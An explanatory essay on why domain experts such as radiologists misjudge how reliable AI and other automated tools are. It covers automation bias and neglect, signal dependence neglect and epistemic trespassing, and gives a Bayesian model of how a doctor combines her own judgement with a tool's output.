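# Why domain experts misjudge the reliability of tools outside their expertise

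## Knowing a subject and knowing a tool

Radiologists, pilots, lawyers and programmers do much of their work with automated tools that propose answers, such as a marked X-ray, a flight path, a draft brief or a block of code. These tools are sometimes wrong, and hospitals, airlines and firms usually count on the professional to catch the mistakes. Having a person check, correct or stop an automated system is called *human oversight*. It assumes that someone who knows the work will also know when the tool is going wrong.

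That assumption confuses two kinds of knowledge. *Subject expertise* is skill in the work itself, such as reading X-rays, flying or programming. *Tool knowledge* is knowing how often a given tool errs, on which cases, and what its errors look like. Years of practice build subject expertise but don't necessarily build tool knowledge. Psychologists use the term *fractionated expertise* when someone is skilled at some tasks of a profession but has little skill at others. Expert intuition needs regular patterns and prompt feedback to develop, and a doctor may get plenty of feedback about patients but very little about software.

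### Three judgements

Asking whether an expert can "judge the tool" could mean any of these:

- Is this output right?
- How often is the tool right?
- On which cases does it fail?

Subject expertise is most directly useful for judging a single output. A radiologist who doubts a fracture marked by a tool can look at the bone. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, found 86 occasions on which five or more radiologists contradicted the tool. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, mostly because the tool had missed a fracture. This is a strong result, but it reflects a majority vote rather than the judgment of one doctor on a busy shift. The count also leaves out cases in which the doctors and the tool made the same mistake.

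An expert has to check the content of an output, because its surface may not show whether it is right. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) compared the confident right and confident wrong answers of a language model that runs on users' own devices. The two sets were statistically equivalent on fifteen features that a user can see. The comparison did not involve any users, and someone who knew the subject could still have checked the content.

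A tool's *reliability* is how often it is right, overall and for each kind of case. Skill at the work does not give experts this knowledge. Somebody has to record the tool's outputs and count how many prove correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a sepsis-warning model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez argues that clinicians cannot judge performance across a population because they see alerts one patient at a time. This seems right for the misses, which produce no alert to notice, but is a little harder to accept for the false alarms, which a ward could in principle have counted.

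A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a tool goes wrong, together with the conditions that cause it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) represents what a user would need to know about all of a tool's failure modes as a function *m*: *x* → {T, F}, which assigns to each input *x* the value "true" if the user trusts the tool to get it right and "false" if not. Someone with a perfect *m* would accept every good output and redo every bad one. Real users build theirs from limited experience with the tool, and a software update can make it outdated.

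### The portable scanner

An invented case shows how much these judgements can differ. A tool reads 1,000 chest X-rays and gets 50 wrong. Most of the errors are in the 100 images taken with a portable scanner, which staff wheel to the bedside.

| Images | Number | Tool's errors | Tool right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| Other scanners | 900 | 10 | 98.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

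A doctor has time to recheck 100 images and picks the clinically hardest ones, which show faint shadows, overlapping structures, or patients with several diseases at once. Suppose these images come evenly from all the scanners and clinical difficulty is unrelated to the tool's errors. Then ten of them are from portable scanners, where she can expect four errors, and ninety are from the other scanners, where she can expect one. She can expect to find about five errors in total, while a colleague who rechecks the 100 portable images can expect to find 40.

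She would have expected to find the same number of errors, five in a hundred, by choosing images at random. She chose the images that a doctor is most likely to misread, which would be a sensible way to check a junior colleague's work, but this tool's errors don't follow that pattern. Even if she judges each output flawlessly and corrects every error she sees, 45 of the 50 errors remain. Her sample does happen to give a good estimate of the overall error rate, since 5 errors in 100 suggests a tool that is right 95% of the time. Her colleague, who found eight times as many errors, would badly overestimate the rate if he took his sample as typical.

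In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial tools on 1,707 X-rays from a Turkish hospital, about a fifth of them portable, and checked the results against CT scans. For fluid around the lungs, one tool's sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) was 72.3% on standard images and 44.7% on portable ones. The other tool's fell only from 85.6% to 82.6%. A radiologist would expect some trouble with portable images, which are often harder for people to read too, but she couldn't know from radiology alone which product would miss more than half the cases on them.

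The invented doctor does so badly because clinical difficulty and tool error are unrelated in her hospital. Elsewhere, how closely the two are related varies a good deal. Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, gave the same 30 mammograms to 35 human readers and an AI model. The model failed on seven cases. Most readers failed on six cases, one of which was among the model's seven. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, they would share one or two cases by chance. But the sample is tiny, and Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, found that a model of the same family did better on cases where radiologists agreed more with one another.

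Results for language models are just as mixed. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types of task. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and found it easy to count objects and read text in images, where the models were weak. The prompts were meant to make models fail, which may well exaggerate the contrast. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of +0.52 on a different set of language tasks. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports that models also tend to do better on the Dutch word puzzles where people do better, although one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements had missed. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found no reliable relation in either direction for grading short written answers.

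The mismatch may partly come from a model's training data. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), human scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, but on topics unfamiliar to the models, their scores were near chance at every level.

How hard people find a case sometimes predicts whether a tool will get it wrong and sometimes misleads, and an expert cannot tell which without a record of this tool's performance on these cases. People seem to rely on it regardless. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people project human difficulty onto AI, which distorts their beliefs about how well it performs. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's separate abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they do not.

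### Too much weight and too little

Someone who misunderstands a tool can rely on it too much or too little. *Automation bias* is giving a tool's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, and *automation neglect* is giving it less. In medicine, either error can leave a patient with a wrong diagnosis. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) use the terms this way in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, where they report an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. On balance, they found automation neglect.

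A single belief can produce both errors. A doctor who knows that the scanner tool is right 95% of the time, and trusts every output equally on that basis, will trust its results on portable images far too much and its results on all other images slightly too little.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a further mistake, *signal dependence neglect*, which is treating the tool's output as independent of one's own judgment when both rest on the same information. If the doctor and the tool read the same X-ray, a fold of skin that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung may mislead both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent assessments. A correct calculation would weight each assessment by its accuracy and discount for the information they share.

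Relying too much on a tool can lead to an *error of commission*, which is following wrong output, or an *error of omission*, which is missing something the tool did not flag. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both. The researchers gave 120 senior medical students nine prescribing tasks on a simulated hospital system, each containing one dangerous prescription. Students missed the danger in 49% of scenarios with no alerts and 8% with correct alerts. When the system failed to flag the dangerous drug and raised a false alert about a safe one, they missed the danger 78% of the time. They also withheld the safe drug 64% of the time, compared with 7% when there were no alerts. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check, and the students had access to a standard drug reference.

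Omission errors seem harder to guard against. A user can see a false alert and doubt it, but a missing alert gives them no particular reason to check anything unless they already know when the tool tends to miss things.

### Measuring misjudgement

Lyell and colleagues' figures show what students did, but not how accurate the students believed the alerts to be, and much of the research on experts and tools has the same gap. Researchers study misjudgement by asking for estimates, watching whether people follow advice, or comparing forecasts with outcomes.

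The most direct way to measure how reliable people think a tool is is to ask them for a number. If a doctor estimates that the scanner tool is right 90% of the time and it is right 95% of the time, her estimate is five points too low. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) scores people's estimates of their own performance in the same way, subtracting the actual number correct from the estimated number. Many studies instead ask for a rating of trust or quality, which can't be checked against a true value. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to spot people near railway tracks. Missing a barely visible person lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing an easily visible one lowered it by about 12 points more. The AI missed someone in both cases, so the ratings reflected something besides the number of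 errors, perhaps a guess about what such a mistake implies for future performance. Even an accurate numerical estimate doesn't show whether someone knows which cases the tool gets wrong, so the doctor with the pile of hard images could correctly answer "95%" and still be checking the wrong ones.

Studies of reliance usually have a person decide, see the tool's advice, and decide again. The simplest scores are the share of final answers that agree with the tool, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches, and, for numerical answers, how far the person moves towards the advice. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, such scores describe reliance without establishing whether it was appropriate. For that, one has to separate right advice from wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes, using a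 scheme from Schemmer and colleagues:

| At first the person is | The advice is | Person keeps the answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Each row yields a rate:

- Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)
- Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

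A doctor who starts out wrong on 40 images where the tool is right, and switches to the tool's answer on 30 of them, has a relative AI reliance of 0.75. This figure means little without relative self-reliance, because someone who always gave in to the tool would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a cruder pair of rates that also shows why both measures are needed. On questions from an American law school entrance test, participants who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of the correct AI answers but recovered from only 47.5% of the wrong ones. No other form of support in the study did better.

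These rates cover only cases in which one party was right and the other wrong. They leave out cases in which doctor and tool share a mistake from the start, which are the cases that signal dependence neglect makes dangerous. People's behaviour also doesn't show what caused it. Agarwal and colleagues say they remain agnostic on whether their radiologists combined the evidence badly or combined it well from a wrong picture of the tool. The choice of participants also limits the evidence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers.

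Forecasts come closest to measuring how well someone knows a tool. The researcher asks the person to predict whether the tool will get a case right, then checks the result. With enough forecasts, the researcher can measure the person's *calibration*, which is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. If a person is well calibrated, about ninety of every hundred forecasts they make at 90% confidence should come true. Forecasts can also show where an error comes from. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) scores people's average forecast of an AI's choices on a scale from 0, which matches what people chose, to 1, which matches what the AI chose. The average forecast was substantially closer to the human choices, though some individuals may still have forecast well.

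Money makes people take forecasts more seriously, but the results can be ambiguous. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI attempt ten diagrams and paid them ten cents each time they correctly predicted whether it would succeed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on further diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for a success. Bids averaged 27 cents among people who had seen one error in ten, 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. Someone who cared only about average winnings would bid 50 cents times their estimated chance of success, so a bid of 27 cents corresponds to an estimate of 54%, even though these participants had just watched the tool succeed nine times out of ten. Their low bids could reflect distrust of the tool, dislike of risk,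 or doubt that they could write a good prompt.

Anthis and colleagues suggest distinguishing *alignment*, how well a tool matches what the user expected beforehand, from *clarity*, how well the user understands what it can and cannot do. Experience can bring clarity even when alignment is poor, so a tool with strange failures may become predictable with use, a change that a single early round of forecasts would miss.

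All of these measures except the ratings and the counts of agreement require a right answer to compare against, and in medicine that answer is often other experts' opinion. Agarwal and colleagues used the judgments of five senior chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. The tool therefore counts as wrong whenever it differs from the panel.

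## Theories of why expertise stops at a boundary

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments that showed flaws in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions very quickly. They ended up agreeing on most points, including two conditions that must hold before intuition can become a skill.

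Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" treats intuition as a form of recognition. A nurse on a ward for newborns may sense that a baby has an infection before the blood test comes back, because something about the baby matches cases in her memory, even if she can't say what it is. For this to work, the environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the nurse must have the chance to learn them through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. Cues can be valid without being certain, so poker players can become skilled even though good bets often lose. Stock traders have much less to learn from, since a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict it.

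People can't tell from how an intuition feels whether these conditions held. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he went on feeling just as sure that he knew each candidate. Confidence depends largely on how well the available information fits together, so weak, redundant evidence can make someone very sure. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by the environment and by the person's history of learning it.

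Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that competence depends heavily on the task. Researchers who studied experts in fields such as physics, where the material holds still, had reached different conclusions from researchers who studied clinical psychologists and others who judge human behaviour. Kahneman and Klein summarise the professions he reviewed:

| Performance of experienced people | Professions |
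|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

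Kahneman and Klein believe that expertise in most professions is fractionated, meaning that professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. An auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Success at one task can make people too confident about another. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced, though both judgments concern the same firm. It seems about as easy to confuse skill at reading X-rays with skill at judging a tool that reads them.

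Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid in its early stages. He felt patients' tongues before each prediction and was always right, because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease. Hogarth calls a learning environment *wicked* when feedback is poor, misleading or missing, and *kind* when it is accurate and plentiful.

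Hogarth and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the setting in which someone learns with the setting in which they use what they learned. They call the environment kind if the two settings match apart from random variation, and wicked if they differ systematically. In a wicked environment, more experience may not help.

### Learning how a new tool fails

Kahneman and Klein agree that algorithms that replace human judgment need human supervisors, and they worry that the supervisors will become passive. Their two conditions also suggest that even an attentive supervisor may never get the chance to learn how the tool fails.

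The first condition requires a cue that accompanies the tool's errors, such as the portable scanner in the invented hospital described earlier, which used a tool to read X-rays. Other tools may offer no such cue. The language model's confident right and wrong answers, for example, matched on fifteen visible features. Some cues may also be too weak for people to notice. Kahneman and Klein point out that statistical analysis is better than people at finding weak regularities, so analyzing a log of the tool's errors might reveal a pattern that no doctor would notice.

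The second condition requires feedback, but a good tool rarely errs, which leaves few examples to learn from. Many of those errors also go unseen. If the tool and the doctor both miss a small fracture, nobody records a mistake, and the patient may turn up weeks later at another clinic. Suppose the tool makes 40 errors in a year and the doctor catches 30. She will think it made 30 and will learn only about the kinds of error she is good at catching, so the tool will look most reliable on the cases she is least able to check.

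Acting on the tool's output can distort the feedback further. A sepsis alert may lead a doctor to give antibiotics early, and if the patient stays well, a correct alert looks like a false alarm. In other cases, an alert may lead to extra tests that find something the same tests would have found in many patients without alerts. The tool then looks better than it is, for much the same reason the typhoid doctor did.

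Hogarth and colleagues also describe a "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever once gave them a bad result and so never find out whether that result was typical. A doctor who sees two bad errors in the first week may stop consulting the tool, and then she can't learn whether her opinion of it is wrong. This would produce automation neglect, whereas errors that doctors don't notice would tend to produce automation bias, and the same hospital could easily have both.

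Suppose the supplier then updates the tool, and the new version handles portable images well but has trouble with children's X-rays. The doctor's experience now directs her attention to the wrong images. Hogarth and colleagues note that people tend to assume that past and present match, partly because the assumption takes little effort. Even someone who suspects a mismatch may not know how to correct for it.

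An expert may well feel sure of the tool throughout, since its readings usually agree with hers. Signal dependence neglect, the failure to account for how pieces of evidence depend on each other, would lead her to overweight that agreement. Repetitive evidence of this kind makes people overconfident.

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that people who get poor feedback can also learn from others' experience. Medical students first study what thousands of earlier researchers found, then practise on the wards with a senior doctor who corrects them. Hospitals could in principle do the same for a tool by pooling the errors they find and teaching staff to recognise them. But these lessons may go out of date sooner than medical ones, because software can change before anyone has finished the teaching materials, while a broken wrist looks much as it did fifty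 years ago.

### Judging outside one's field

Philosophers have asked what experts are entitled to believe outside their field. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses the title phrase to describe people who are competent in one field passing judgment in another where they are not. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

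Ballantyne defines a *field* by a set of questions, and a field can be much narrower than an academic discipline. An *expert* in a field must have enough relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to evaluate that evidence well. A *hybridized question* requires evidence or skills from two or more fields. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all have expertise relevant to what killed the dinosaurs.

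The question "How reliable is this tool on my cases?" fits Ballantyne's definition well, though he doesn't discuss automated tools. A radiologist knows which patients come to her hospital and what a correct reading looks like. The tool's developers know what images they trained it on, how it did in their tests and what they changed in the last update. Their figure of 95% comes from their own test images. The radiologist's impression comes from the right patients, but it depends on which errors she happened to notice. She may lack the developers' evidence because they won't release it, or she may have it but lack the statistical skill to work out what it implies for her patients.

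Once she realises this, Ballantyne argues, she has a reason to lower her confidence, even if she can find no flaw in her reasoning. He considers three defences she might offer:

- The other field has no evidence or skills that bear on her view.
- Evidence from her own field settles the question.
- Her skills transfer to the other field.

The expert could hardly claim that test results have no bearing on a tool's reliability. Evidence from her own department might settle the question if staff had checked thousands of the tool's outputs against later scans, but then she would have acquired knowledge of the tool and would no longer be trespassing. Her remaining defence is that her expertise transfers to judging the tool, and Ballantyne expects this defence to be among the most common.

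Research on transfer gives experts some reason, though not much, to think their skills will work outside their field. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys shot at an underwater target with an air gun. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had not. In another study, Brazilian children could do sums while selling snacks in the street but could not solve similar problems on paper at school. Ballantyne concludes that experts can reasonably expect their skills to transfer when they know that two problems share an underlying structure, and should otherwise be doubtful.

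The radiologist's years of supervising trainees should help her judge the tool if it goes wrong for the same reasons they do, but she can't assume this without checking. Ballantyne compares the overconfident expert to a classical pianist who has never studied jazz but says he can play it, and who ought to sit down and play. A doctor could do the equivalent by predicting which cases the tool will get wrong and having someone score her predictions.

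Ballantyne accepts that people can reasonably make a judgment without all the relevant evidence, since nobody ever has all of it. A mechanic who has run a reliable five-minute test on an engine, for example, can reasonably skip another test that takes hours. But the mechanic knows that the short test is reliable, while a doctor with a general impression of a tool usually doesn't know whether her impression is. Ballantyne advises experts who trespass on another field to try out their answers on a colleague from that field.

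In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley are more sympathetic to trespassers, arguing that people who stray outside their field have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. But they think a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which involves taking the field's opinions and debates very seriously and being cautious about dissent. They regard this as practical know-how that comes from long experience in a field, and they think trespassers almost always lack it. Their defence therefore seems to excuse very few people. A doctor with statistical training and her hospital's own data, for example, might analyse a tool's errors competently and still not know which published trials the specialists no longer believe.

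Knowing whom to defer to is itself hard. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, an outsider who tries to decide which of two experts to trust, perhaps by weighing their financial interests, makes an error much like trespassing. A doctor choosing between a supplier's assurances and an academic critic's warnings is in roughly that position.

The boundaries of expertise can also be disputed, and *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a blog post about Ballantyne's essay, asks who gets to define them. This matters for tools because a supplier could dismiss a doctor's complaint by saying she doesn't understand software, even though she may be the only person who has seen the tool fail.

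### When knowledge gets in the way

In the accounts so far, subject expertise doesn't help people judge a tool, but some researchers think it can do harm. *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (Dane, 2010) examines *cognitive entrenchment*, a high level of stability in the mental frameworks a person uses to organise a subject. Those frameworks let experts quickly see what matters in a familiar case, but can lead them to treat a new problem as an old one.

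Larrick and Feiler describe a study by Wood and Lynch in which consumers read about a new allergy medicine. Those who knew a lot about the subject learned less than those who knew little, apparently because they assumed there was nothing more to know. When a cue signalled that the product was new, the knowledgeable consumers paid attention and learned more than the others. This fits Dane's view that entrenchment varies with the task and with what people attend to, and that experts can overcome it. A prominent notice of what has changed in a software update might similarly help a radiologist, though findings about consumers and allergy medicine may well not apply to hospital software.

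Expert skill can also depend on how information is presented. In another study that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from lists of the features visible in them, or from both. Junior doctors were more accurate when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even though it was correct. It seems to have interfered with their usual way of looking. A tool that gives a doctor a list of findings might do the same, and she would probably not blame the tool for the resulting mistakes.

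Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, predicts that experts will do worse than novices when a new problem looks like a familiar one but has different causes. In this account, the resemblance triggers the expert's pattern recognition, which produces a wrong answer that feels just like a correct one, so she has no reason to check it. If she does think it over, she reasons with her own field's models and may only find better arguments for the mistake. Other people still treat her as an authority, which keeps her confident. A novice doesn't see a familiar pattern and so proceeds cautiously.

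Mars expects the error to be most common and severe when two fields use the same words for different things, people want an immediate answer, and feedback comes late. All three conditions could easily apply to a professional using an AI tool. For example, a tool's "90% confidence" sounds like a colleague saying she is 90% sure, but it may be a much better or worse guide to whether the answer is correct.

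The paper is theoretical and reports no test of the prediction, though Mars says an experimental setup is forthcoming. Its main example is the 2008 financial crisis, in which banks relied on models built by people with doctorates in physics and mathematics. Traders respond to models of the market, whereas particles don't respond to a physicist's model, and Mars argues that the modellers missed this difference because the equations looked the same. That may be right, but the case doesn't compare experts with novices at the same task. Mars observes that novices would not have built the models at all, but the same is true of almost any sophisticated system that fails. Kahneman and Klein's example of long-term political forecasting offers only weaker support, since the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers but apparently no worse.

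The theory predicts that knowing which images doctors find hard can make a doctor worse at finding a tool's errors. Suppose again that an X-ray tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 images, but that only two are in the 200 images doctors find hardest and 48 are in the 800 easier ones. A doctor who rechecks 100 of the hard images can expect to find one error. If she rechecked 100 images chosen at random from the full set, she could expect to find five.

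Real tools differ in how closely their errors match what people find difficult, so Mars may be right about some and wrong about others.

### Experts who know their limits

Klein's experience suggests a more favourable picture of experts. He and Kahneman report that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to make judgments outside their area of competence. Forecasters know that people in another place understand its weather better, and structural engineers know when to call in someone who works with different materials. This resembles the know-how about deference that Levy and Varley think trespassers lack. Kahneman and Klein connect this restraint with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

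They offer this as an impression of the experts Klein has studied and give no figures. Larrick and Feiler do cite figures for weather forecasters, who were almost perfectly calibrated. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. That result concerns the forecasters' own subject, and Larrick and Feiler add that in many other studies experts' greater accuracy rarely comes with better calibration. Still, the same daily feedback could plausibly teach forecasters about their tools. A forecaster who uses a new computer model to predict rain finds out the next day whether it was right, and can repeat this hundreds of times a year. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a tool missed a tumour, or may never learn.

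Experts can also notice that a case is strange. Some doctors are good at realising that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar category and that they need to search deliberately for the diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein count this as a mark of real expertise and distinguish it from the ability to tell one's own good intuitions from bad ones, which even experts don't seem to have. Noticing anomalies should help experts catch some of a tool's failures. A radiologist who sees an X-ray of a patient with a rare implant may rightly wonder whether the tool's training data included one. But if the tool misses faint fluid on a routine portable image, both the image and the tool's answer may look ordinary to her.

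## A model of combining one's own judgement with a tool's

Even when neither the image nor the output looks strange, a doctor has to decide how far a tool's answer should change her mind. Agarwal and colleagues model this decision with a formula fitted to the beliefs of radiologists in their experiment. The formula distinguishes between two errors, giving the tool's evidence the wrong weight and forgetting that the tool and the doctor looked at the same image.

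### The formula

The formula works with odds. A 10% chance of disease is odds of 1 to 9, and new evidence multiplies the odds. If a shadow is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, seeing one turns 1 to 9 into 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the doctor's final log odds are a term for the tool plus a term for herself (a vertical bar means "given"):

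log [pₕ(ωᵢ = 1 | sᵢᴬ, sᵢₕᴴ) / pₕ(ωᵢ = 0 | sᵢᴬ, sᵢₕᴴ)] =  
b · log [πₕ(sᵢᴬ | ωᵢ = 1, s̃) / πₕ(sᵢᴬ | ωᵢ = 0, s̃)] +  
d · log [πₕ(ωᵢ = 1 | sᵢₕᴴ) / πₕ(ωᵢ = 0 | sᵢₕᴴ)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, h | The case, and the human who judges it |
| ωᵢ | The truth about the case: 1 if the disease is present, 0 if it is absent |
| sᵢᴬ | The tool's output |
| sᵢₕᴴ | The doctor's own information about the case |
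| pₕ | The probability the doctor believes |
| πₕ | The correct probability, given how evidence and disease actually go together |
| s̃ | The part of her own information that she allows for when she interprets the output |
| b | The weight she gives the tool's evidence |
| d | The weight she gives her own evidence, including how common the disease is |

A doctor who combines everything correctly has b = d = 1 and allows for all her own information when interpreting the tool's output (s̃ = sᵢₕᴴ). Automation bias means she gives the tool more weight than her own evidence (b > d), and automation neglect means she gives it less (b < d). If b and d are both one half, her estimate moves towards even odds, but she favours neither source. Signal dependence neglect (s̃ = ∅, the empty set) means she interprets the output as if she had never seen the X-ray herself.

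Take the patient with odds of 1 to 9. The doctor's reading multiplies the odds by 3, which gives 25%. Across all patients, the tool's output is nine times as common with the disease as without it. If she treats this as independent evidence, she multiplies again:

1/9 × 3 × 9 = 3, or odds of 3 to 1, a 75% chance.

But the tool may have picked up much the same shadow that she has already counted. Suppose that among patients whose X-rays look to her like this one, the output is only twice as common with the disease. The right calculation is then:

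1/9 × 3 × 2 = 2/3, or odds of 2 to 3, a 40% chance.

A weight of b raises the tool's factor to the power b. With d = 1, the doctor's final estimate would be:

| Factor she uses for the tool | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, allowing for shared evidence | 32% | 40% | 57% |
| 9, as if independent | 50% | 75% | 96% |

The doctor who ends at 50% makes both mistakes. Someone who knew only that the right answer was 40% would think she had trusted the tool too much, although she gave its evidence only half weight.

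### When advice does harm

In the model, the doctor acts when the odds of disease, as she estimates them, exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If the two are equally harmful, she orders a further test when her estimated probability of disease is above 50%. Working alone, she estimates 25% and orders nothing, which is also the right decision at the correct combined estimate of 40%. Automation neglect gives her an estimate of 32%, which doesn't change her decision. Counting the shadow twice raises her estimate to 75%, and she orders a test that the evidence doesn't justify. This is a worse decision than the one she made alone, even though the tool gave her real information.

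Agarwal and colleagues prove that if d = 1, automation neglect alone cannot make a doctor's decisions worse, judged on the evidence available. A doctor who allows for the shared evidence but gives the tool too little weight wastes some of the advice, because she moves towards the right answer and stops short of it. If she crosses a cutoff on the way, she would also have crossed it with perfect reasoning. Automation bias can make her decisions worse because she can overshoot the right answer, as the doctor who ends at 57% does.

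If d is below 1, even an output that carries no information can change the doctor's decision. Suppose a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, roughly the ratio the researchers inferred from their radiologists' choices. The cutoff for ordering the test is then 33%. The doctor's own estimate of 25% is below it, but if seeing any output makes her give that estimate only half weight, she ends at 37% and orders the test.

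Signal dependence neglect can make advice harmful whatever the weights, as long as the tool has some influence, and can even move the doctor's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a tool gives a 60% chance of fluid around the lungs, which would be worrying for most patients, but the doctor has already seen an unmistakable sign of fluid. On images with that sign, the tool usually gives 95%. The 60% should therefore make her a little less sure, but it makes her more sure if she forgets that the tool's estimate also reflects the sign she saw. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the naive and correct interpretations pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of their radiologists' assessments.

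How much overlap is too much? Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work this out for a person who knows exactly how accurate she and the tool are, and whose only mistake is to treat them as independent. Each of them averages many small clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the tool's clues that she already has. Below one half, the tool always improves her estimates. Above one half, a weak tool makes them worse, and the tool helps only if its precision exceeds

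(τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1),

where precision is one divided by the variance, τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows before examining the case, and τ_H is the precision of her own evidence. If τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the overlap is 60%, the tool needs a precision of more than 0.4. If the overlap is above 75%, the doctor with the tool never beats both the doctor alone and the tool alone.

So a doctor could know a tool's overall reliability perfectly and still do worse with it than without it. Amin and colleagues also give an example of how much independence matters. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and a tool each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags mean an 83% chance. If the tool repeated the doctor's reading, two flags would still mean 6.5%. For any single patient, the doctor would see the same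 two flags in either case.

### What only data can settle

We can calculate what follows from a given set of weights and degree of overlap, but we need data to find out which weights doctors actually use, or whether the right factor for a given output is 2 or 9. Agarwal and colleagues used radiologists' judgements of the same patients with and without the tool, and compared them with a panel's diagnosis. The version of the model that fitted best had signal dependence neglect, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

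With those weights, the doctor in the worked example ends at 40%, almost exactly the right answer, because her two mistakes happen to cancel. If the tool's true factor, given her own evidence, were one half, the right answer would be 14%, but she would still be at 40%. Because the mistakes cancel in the worked example, correcting only one could be worse than correcting neither. A campaign that persuaded her to give the tool full weight (b = 1) and changed nothing else would take her to 77%.

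The shape of the formula is an assumption. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested it on 377 Americans who judged whether people in photographs were over 21. Participants gave a probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and then gave a second probability. They changed their answer most when they were nearly certain and the AI contradicted them, whereas under the log-odds formula people who are nearly certain should barely change it.

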